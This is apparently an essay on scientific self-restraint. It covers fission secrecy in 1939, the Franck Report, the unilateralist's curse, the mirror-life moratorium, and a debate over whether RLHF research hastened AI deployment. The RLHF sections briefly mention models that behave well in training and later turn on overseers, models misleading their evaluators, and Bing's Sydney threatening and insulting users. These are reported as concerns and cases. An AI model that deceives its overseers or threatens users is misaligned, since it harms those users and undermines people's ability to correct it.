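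On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. Their surviving correspondence shows that Szilard asked for little at first. He wrote that some American physicists were discussing whether to stop publication but had decided nothing, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable followed, and Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, testified in 1967 that the French assumed Szilard had given up the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

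Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on March 15, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to hold the Columbia papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. Once he heard of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

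A definite proposal reached Paris only on March 31, in a cable from Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that the plan would work.

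Joliot-Curie cabled back on April 5 that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard replied that those neutrons were a harmless kind, released some seconds after fission. Joliot-Curie answered that he favored publishing. In a letter of April 19 he explained that newspapers and journals in several countries were already describing the energy that fission could release. He accepted the idea of an agreement but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

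Weart adds other motives, drawn partly from later testimony and interviews. The French believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They feared that a rival would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money to develop nuclear power. They also knew the scheme only as the project of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have influenced them more.

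On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The French had overestimated how replaceable they were. They believed scientists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment in early 1939, the group at Columbia, which was offering to wait.

### What the publication did in Germany

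German officials reacted within weeks. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that the head of research at the German army's weapons office told his staff to collect everything published on fission as soon as the March result was known. In April the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the army about a possible explosive, and the physicist Georg Joos alerted the ministry responsible for research. Harteck said after the war that he had written because science was short of money. Weart attributes both letters, and a British physicist's warning to his own government, to the April paper.

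So the French papers did help start official programs. But even if Joliot-Curie had agreed to Weisskopf's proposal, every German physics institute would still have had the March paper in its library. Only a pact made in February could have prevented that, and Szilard had nothing definite to offer then. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Katja Grace's study of Szilard for an AI safety institute, concludes that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project. It adds that the delay may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

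Germany's project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about 10 million Reichsmarks over the whole war, a thousandth of what the United States spent on the bomb. Popp and de Klerk argue that the German scientists deliberately avoided progress so that politicians wouldn't become interested in a bomb. This is hard to establish, because they infer the scientists' intention from work the scientists didn't do. The physicist Hans Bethe (2000) makes a narrower claim in *The German Uranium Project*. He concludes from secret recordings of captured German physicists that Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, can't have been working on a bomb, because in 1945 he could not calculate how much uranium one needs.

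### The American silence and the graphite measurement

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also proposed paying young physicists for withholding their work, since they needed publications to build a reputation. The government declined to organize anything, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

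They did so that summer, after two physicists at Berkeley published evidence in June that uranium can turn into a new element, neptunium. The two didn't realize that this was the first step towards plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Louis Turner of Princeton had just agreed to withhold a paper that predicted the rest of the process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested at the Berkeley paper, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a national research committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would release the harmless ones, circulate the rest privately, and eventually publish those with their original dates.

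The editors agreed to Breit's plan. It was much like the one that had failed fourteen months earlier, but France was now collapsing, and the request came from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The withheld papers appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

Withholding publication can also reveal that secret research is under way. In April 1940 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that Germany had reportedly stopped publishing on uranium and was working on it in secret, and he suggested reconsidering their own policy. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

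Historians disagree most about one withheld measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, came to agree with Szilard, and Fermi gave in. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in Germany, and the German project turned to heavy water. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

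In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the German reports and came to a different view. The figures below are in millibarns, which measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron.

| Source | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's theoretical estimate for carbon, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi's withheld measurement, 1940 | 3.0 |
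| Bothe's figure for carbon, 1941 | 7.5 |
| Highest value at which a chain reaction could work, by a German calculation | 7.8 |
| Bothe's figure for his graphite, impurities included | 9.2 |
| Modern value for carbon | 3.2 |

Heisenberg had already predicted the number that Fermi withheld. Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The army knew about it when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was also desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because its steelworks needed it. American physicists had the luck to find unusually pure coke from an oil company in Pennsylvania, and they got the highest wartime priority for turning it into graphite. Fermi had been lucky too, since errors in his method brought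 him close to the right answer, and a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

Park and colleagues have the stronger argument. Bothe would have learned from a published figure of 3.0 that his graphite was dirty, but he would still have had no clean graphite. Publication might have saved the Germans a few months of confusion. Pegram's decision was still a good one in 1940, when nobody at Columbia knew what coke Germany had and withholding one number did little harm.

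### Joining, leaving and protesting

After secrecy failed in 1939, Szilard tried to keep Germany from getting the bomb first. He drafted the letter Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt that August. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Wellerstein argues that the letter mattered less than people think, and that a British report in 1941 did far more to start the American bomb program.

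Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, joined the British effort for the same reason as Szilard. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in early 1944. That March, he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Towards the end of the year, he learned that Germany had long since given up trying to build a bomb, and he resigned and returned to England. In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat, John Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

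Rotblat wrote this account forty years later, so the dinner conversation in particular rests on his memory. He also wrote that many other scientists had stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they joined any debate about its use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, in Rotblat's judgment, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

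*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilard's generation, argues that these scientists sped up a dangerous technology because of a mistaken belief about a rival. The criticism is too harsh for the early years of the war, when it was reasonable to fear a German bomb and nobody could check whether Germany was close to one. It is fairer for the end of 1944. Rotblat, who had joined because of that fear, left when it no longer applied, while colleagues who had given the same reason for joining found new reasons to stay.

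On June 11, 1945, a committee of seven scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, completed the Franck Report, which they hoped would influence how the government used the bomb. They did not claim to be experts on world politics, but argued that they had to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger that secrecy kept from the public. They predicted that other countries would catch up within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The scientists had predicted this timing more accurately than General Groves, who had expected it to take up to twenty years.

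A panel of four senior physicists advised the government otherwise on June 16. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised, even though they had just made a recommendation on the largest of them.

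In July Szilard petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version of the petition, dated July 17. It went through army channels, and Truman apparently never saw it. Some of their colleagues disagreed with the signers. In a poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory that month, the most popular choice, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

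Teller, who had pressed for secrecy in 1939, refused to sign. He told Szilard in a letter that July that scientists were not entitled to a say in the bomb's use just because they happened to have worked it out. He wanted the facts made public so that the people could decide, and thought that using the bomb in combat might help convince them that another war would be fatal. But in *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), he recalled wanting to sign until Oppenheimer told him it was improper for scientists to use their prestige to make political pronouncements.

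This is the only source for Oppenheimer's remark, and it comes seventeen years later from a man who had testified against him in 1954. But the remark is close to what Oppenheimer's panel wrote at the time. In the previous section's terms, Oppenheimer was treating politics as outside a scientist's role responsibility. Yet he was advising on the bomb's use himself. Applied evenly, his rule would have excluded the panel's advice as well as the petition, but in practice it silenced only the scientists whom officials had not consulted.

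In *Linkpost*, Lauro Langosco (2022) reviews a study that attributes the scientists' failure to their poor grasp of the institutions around them. Langosco accepts this explanation but doubts the study's stronger claim that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. The petition also had little time to work, since the signers finished it less than three weeks before Hiroshima. By then the government had spent three years and nearly two billion dollars on a weapon and was preparing to use it.

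### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow work on the bomb, because other people could do his job. But one French group ended secrecy for everyone by deciding to publish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg study situations like this, in which any member of a group can act alone and the action affects everyone. The member most optimistic about the action then decides for all, so the action happens too often, even if everybody means well. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

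Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and that five groups could each publish it. Each group has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging that it should be published. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. If they published only when at least three of the five were in favor, the chance of publication would fall to about 6%.

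Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, as Szilard and Weisskopf tried to do by cable. But the groups may not know who the others are, they may still disagree after talking, and sometimes sharing the evidence would itself cause the harm.

Another remedy requires no communication. A group that favors publishing should imagine that every other group has decided against it, and ask why. Often the most likely explanation is that the group in favor has overestimated the benefits. Sensible auction bidders likewise bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated its value most. In one of the paper's worked examples, two groups should each require an apparent benefit of about half a standard deviation before acting, and four groups should each require a full one.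 This remedy requires each group to know roughly how many others there are and to trust them to reason the same way.

The last remedy is to follow a collective decision, such as a majority vote, even when you think it is mistaken. Fermi did this when he agreed to delay the Columbia papers. This works only among people who accept the same vote, so it could not bind Joliot-Curie, who had no part in the discussion between three physicists in New York. Collective rules can also block good actions. If publication would be beneficial and each of the five groups had a 20% chance of wrongly opposing it, a rule requiring unanimity would stop it 67% of the time.

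The curse explains only part of what happened in 1939. Fermi, Bohr and the French all doubted that a bomb was near, and for much the same reason, since they thought it would take tons of ordinary uranium. Their errors were therefore not independent. If all five groups in the example always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would be 20% rather than 67%. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, but the French also worried about credit and funding. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor their principle. People have often done good by acting when most of their peers disapproved, as Rotblat did.

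### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but by the late 2010s several laboratories were doing early work towards one.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that immune systems recognize invaders largely by molecular shape and so might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it either. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread across many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Biologists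 could engineer such a bacterium to depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could deliberately remove it.

They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to support attempts. They also called for controls on some of the steps toward one, such as making a complete mirror genome. They proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

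Most of the 38 authors had been skeptical of the danger at first, and some were giving up their own goal. Kate Adamala and John Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. Giving up that goal makes the warning more credible than one from people with nothing to lose by it, though no experiment can confirm the prediction without making the organism. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

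Scientists have since held follow-up meetings in Manchester, Paris and, on September 28, 2026, Singapore. KZ24 also reports that in 2026 scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general warned of possible catastrophe, and that in July the research organization RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. Governments have moved more slowly. In October RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reported that mirror organisms had appeared in US government documents on dangerous research, and that a ban had been due to come up at a September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, but it reported no agreement. It is hard to decide what to do about mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could make useful drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell.

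Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026), an opinion piece by the lawyer Rahul Matthan, says that the moratorium has held so far. This is weak evidence that the moratorium works, because the warning put a mirror bacterium at least ten years away, so nobody would have built one by now anyway. But because of the warning, leading researchers abandoned the goal before companies or careers depended on it.

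Restraint was easier for the biologists than for the physicists in 1939, for several reasons. The biologists had years to act, rather than the weeks Szilard had. They could publish a 299-page technical report and invite critics to find mistakes in it, while Szilard had to argue in private because explaining the danger would have spread the idea of a bomb. They also brought in their field's pioneers before speaking publicly, while Szilard had to lobby leading physicists one by one. Finally, a country that holds back from making mirror bacteria gives its rivals little advantage, since the organism would threaten whoever made it. In 1939 the physicists feared above all that Germany would carry on after everyone else had stopped.

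The unilateralist's curse still applies to mirror life, because a single laboratory could eventually create it. This is why Adamala and colleagues recommend that governments consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, and want anyone who tries to create mirror life to face several difficult and expensive steps. These measures would work even on a laboratory that was not persuaded by the argument against creating it.

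### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Matthan argues that restraint on mirror life held because five conditions were met at once:

- The field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No state had staked its position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

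He says AI fails all five. He points to the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Thousands of people signed it, but development continued.

He is right that AI is much harder to pause, but one success can't show that all five conditions are necessary, and his other example suggests they aren't. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, though they hadn't agreed that the harm would be uncontainable. They resumed under safety guidelines agreed after a conference at Asilomar in California, because they thought they could contain the harm.

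The comparison with fission fails mainly because AI has far more researchers. In early 1939 two groups were measuring the neutrons from fission, and a few journal editors could control what appeared in print. NeurIPS alone now accepts thousands of papers a year. If 500 research teams could each publish a dangerous method, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance of at least one such mistake would be above 99%. Materials are also less of a barrier in AI. Germany could not have built a graphite reactor from a journal article because it lacked the graphite, but a company that already has the chips can try a training method the week it is published.

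Mirror life differs from AI mainly in that its dangerous goal is easy to separate from the useful research around it. Chemists can keep making mirror drugs without assembling a mirror cell. Much AI research is dual use, and AI has no equivalent of the complete mirror genome, a point at which everyone could agree to stop.

Some narrower kinds of AI research may have such a stopping point. Matthan suggests AI systems that design organisms without human direction. Specialists in that field might agree on the danger, and the rest of AI research could continue without that work. The student's training method is more like the neutron measurements of 1939. It is useful in itself, other groups will probably find it, and keeping it secret would give whoever already has it an unknown amount of extra time.

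## Training from human feedback: whether safety research can speed up deployment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers at OpenAI began developing it in 2017 to make AI systems do what people intend. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Unlike the physicists of 1939, who knew that their results might help someone build a weapon, the researchers behind RLHF were trying to make AI safer. Some of their colleagues think they made it more dangerous by helping companies deploy it sooner.

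### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This alone doesn't make it helpful. Given a question, it may respond with more questions, because its training text includes exam papers, where one question often follows another. In its classic form, RLHF turns this model into an assistant in four steps.

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the company trains the model to imitate them. This is *supervised fine-tuning*.
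2. The model writes two or more answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the answer they prefer.
3. The company trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

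The reward model usually rests on the assumption that a person's choice between answers A and B depends only on the gap between their scores:

Chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Training changes the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

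In the last step, the language model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

Quantity to maximize = score − β × distance from the starting model

With a large β the model barely changes, and with a small one it chases the score wherever that leads.

RLHF teaches a model to produce what people approve of, which isn't always what is true or safe. A rater who overlooks a bug will prefer the buggy program if it looks tidier. The method also works for whatever a company tells its raters to prefer, including silence about subjects a government censors.

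Companies still collect human comparisons, but they have changed much of the procedure. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Often another AI model judges the answers against written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as code that passes its tests.

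### From alignment project to commercial chatbot

Paul Christiano led much of the early work on training from human feedback at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from AI, judge a model's actions by their likely consequences, and to train the model to act in ways they approved of. The main alternative was to define human values, or obedience, in a formula.

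He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble. People can't always judge consequences, and a model might behave well in training and later turn on its overseers too fast for anyone to correct it. He wanted to study possible remedies, such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. But all the remedies involved learning from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that it could be done.

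When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with feedback from a program. His manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. The first paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, dealt with video games and simulated robots. In its best-known example, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

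An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to continue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to go beyond RLHF by using debate, started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and published a follow-up that seemed good enough to use in products. Some team members began applying it to products, and their group became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left in early 2021 to work on theory. By his account, ChatGPT came from a different group under John Schulman.

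### Christiano's defense

Christiano still thinks the work on RLHF was worth doing, mainly because researchers have to learn simple methods before harder ones. If nobody has tried RLHF, few people will listen to a proposal for fixing the faults it might have. Researchers also learn more about those faults by building the system than by arguing about them in advance. Many of the more ambitious proposals use the same parts, especially a reward model trained on judgments that are expensive to collect. He also thinks alignment researchers who avoided everything useful to companies would gain no engineering experience, and so would struggle to put any of their ideas into practice.

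He disputes the charge that RLHF hastened dangerous AI by making AI profitable, arguing that it had little effect on profits at the time. Training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered more. He compares holding it back to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against taxation. He also argues that if AI seemed useless for longer, investors would underestimate it and then rush in all at once. He would rather see the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden jump.

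He later added a rough estimate of the harm. His work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

He points out a weakness in his own defense. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of those OpenAI already had, but they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. Alignment researchers could have worked on other things while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF. Learning simple methods first is good advice only if the harder ones can follow soon afterward.

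### How much RLHF did for ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano published the post, thinks the harm was much larger. In his view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and it started a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of this to RLHF.

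Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, rather than because it was trained from human feedback. OpenAI had sold GPT-3 mainly to developers, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. According to the discussion of his post, however, the two versions may have learned from different data. Both also depended on human ratings, so comparing them can't show how a model would have performed without any human feedback.

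The other comparison is with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, known by its code name, Sydney. It threatened and insulted some users. Habryka called it commercially unviable and, relying on an outsider's guess, assumed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

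One participant suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent its bad ones. This would explain both the modest improvement on ordinary tasks and the trouble with Sydney. It also supports the critics' account of how the harm happened, because a company worried about its reputation bases its decision to release a chatbot largely on how badly it can behave.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggests. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new investment would go more directly into building such AI. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks.

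Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner is a real effect, and the main effect of most science and engineering. He is right, but doing something sooner can bring forward harms as well as benefits. If someone else would have developed RLHF a year later, he gave safety researchers a year's head start on studying its faults and gave companies up to a year's head start on products. A defender can't count the first effect in full and dismiss the second by saying RLHF was inevitable.

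### Whether it hides deeper faults

RLHF may also make remaining problems harder to see. A model that has learned to avoid answers people dislike may still have the fault that produced them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worries about this more than about lost time. He thinks progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and RLHF is his main example.

Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the raw behavior. They can also use RLHF to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its evaluators, which is the failure they most need to study. He doubts that withholding RLHF would have forced anyone to find a deeper solution, because companies would have used some other superficial fix. This is a good answer for researchers, but it doesn't help a company director who sees only the finished product and may conclude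 from its good behavior that the hardest work is done.

### Dai's argument about visible problems

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, generalized the dispute in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* in November 2025. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and *illegible* if they overlook it or don't understand it. They are unlikely to allow deployment while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well deploy a system that has an illegible one.

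Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment sooner by removing a reason to wait, and researchers have less time for the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little good and may do harm, much as capabilities research does. He came to this idea while trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment.

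His examples of legible problems are models that help terrorists build biological weapons or that express a wish to exterminate humanity. He gave no examples of illegible problems in the original post, because most readers wouldn't recognize them as real problems and would argue about whether they were. Many people asked for some, so he listed several in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. One is that human morality may be partly a product of competition for status, so an AI system that faithfully carried out our moral views could do terrible things. Another is that the power AI gives people may corrupt them.

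Suppose that each year before deployment adds 10 percentage points to the chance that researchers solve a hidden problem. Leaders will deploy once a visible problem is solved, which will happen in year 5 without extra help. Researchers then have a 50% chance of solving the hidden problem in time. If a talented team joins the work on the visible problem and solves it in year 4, deployment comes a year earlier and the chance falls to 40%. The earlier formula for a research path's worth counted months gained as a benefit, but here they do harm.

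Now suppose that leaders would deploy in year 4 regardless of the team's work. The hidden problem then has a 40% chance with or without the team, so the team's work removes one danger without adding any risk.

Nobody knows in advance which kind of leaders they are dealing with, so it helps to combine the two cases. Assume that a good outcome requires researchers to solve the hidden problem and the world to escape disaster from the visible one. If leaders wait, the team's work lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 points. If they don't wait, the work raises it by 40 points times the chance that the unsolved visible problem would have caused a disaster. The work does more good than harm as long as the chance that leaders would wait stays below a certain level:

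| Chance that the visible problem, left unsolved, causes disaster | The work helps if the chance that leaders would wait is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% |

So Dai's argument is strongest for minor problems that companies insist on fixing, and weakest for serious ones. A chatbot that insults its users is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is bad for business, so a company will hold it back. RLHF fixed problems of this kind, which makes it a better example for Dai than work on keeping models from helping with biological weapons.

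By the same arithmetic, at 10 points a year, if RLHF brought deployment forward by Christiano's estimate of a few days, it would lower the chance of solving the hidden problem in time by about a tenth of a point. Four to eight weeks would lower it by between 0.8 and 1.5 points. Wentworth's worry could matter more. If RLHF hid enough symptoms to slow progress on the hidden problem from 10 points a year to 8, the chance of solving it by year 5 would fall from 50% to 40%, even if the deployment date didn't change.

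Dai himself recommends making hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them because leaders will then wait for a solution. Once a problem becomes visible, further work on it can turn from beneficial to harmful if other hidden problems remain, and the people doing that work should then move to other problems.

Christiano's defense can also be put in these terms. The hidden problem may be how to align systems too capable for people to judge, and researchers may have to align today's models first to learn how. Dai accepts that this can happen, but he would ask how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and whether some even less visible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

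### Good things, degrees and fear

Wentworth distrusted the form of Dai's argument, which was that people shouldn't make a plain improvement because others will respond to it badly. The standard reply, which he didn't necessarily endorse, is that "good things are good". A more careful reply would be to fix the bad response and keep the improvement. Dai asked whether this objection applied equally to the usual case for avoiding capabilities research. Wentworth thought not, because capabilities researchers build the dangerous thing directly. Dai answered that even a very capable model does harm only if other people deploy it too early or fail to secure it, so capabilities researchers could also say that good things are good and trust everyone else to take care of safety.

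Dai has the stronger argument, since every strategic consideration depends on how others will respond. But Wentworth's suspicion is still useful. A researcher who fixes a fault can test whether it is gone, but can only guess whether the fix will lead a company's leaders to change a release date, so that prediction deserves less confidence.

Other readers objected that problems become legible gradually. Dai had said that he was simplifying a spectrum, but the simplification affects his advice, because people often come to understand a partly legible problem after somebody tries to solve it and fails. For example, a series of papers in which attackers defeat every defense against misuse could persuade a government to be more careful. One reader suggested that a person could think about hidden problems and then join Anthropic to explain them to its staff. Dai called this a good point and hoped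 that Carlsmith would do so.

Legible problems are also often easier to solve. One reader thought the best time for safety work is just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can produce a failure in the laboratory and test remedies. By then everyone will see the problem, and Dai's rule would send people away from it just as their work was becoming most productive. The worked example leaves this out because it assumes the same progress every year. If researchers made most of their progress in the last year before deployment, losing that year would take away far more than 10 points, but a talented person working on visible problems that year would also achieve far more.

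From what another reader had seen, the idea that advancing capabilities is almost the worst thing anyone can do had frightened researchers out of thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways. This reader thought that researchers avoided practical experience and so couldn't tell which ideas were feasible, and that the field lost more progress on obscure problems than it gained in delay. Someone else replied that the growth of dangerous capabilities seemed worse than the missed opportunities, but admitted that nobody knew how to study the question without bias. The first reader's point still holds, because capabilities grew mostly through the work of people who had never shared the fear. The cautious researchers may therefore have given up a good deal for very little delay.

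Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by choosing problems that AI companies aren't yet working on but will need to solve by the time they deploy very powerful systems. That is how one reader remembered the message of a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. This rule allows engineering work, but not work that a company would pay for anyway.

### Critch's ranking

Andrew Critch made a similar argument five years before Dai, but he was worried about a different shortage of time. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he scored ten fields by how much new work in them would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective. He also estimated how neglected each field was in 2020 and would be in 2030. Seven of the ten fields are below, with all scores out of 10.

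| Field | Value for existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability of AI systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
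| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch ranks preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, joint last. He expected companies to use it to model consumers only well enough to sell them things. He also thought that alignment research in general speeds up the deployment of powerful systems, which leaves diplomats less time to negotiate international treaties on their use. Researchers would also need time to work on the hidden problems Dai raised.

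The fields at the top of Critch's list help governments make demands of AI companies. A company can refuse to explain its system's decisions if nobody knows how, but it loses that excuse once researchers have published a method. Critch argued that technical researchers should anticipate what the public will want from AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years, and show in advance that it is possible.

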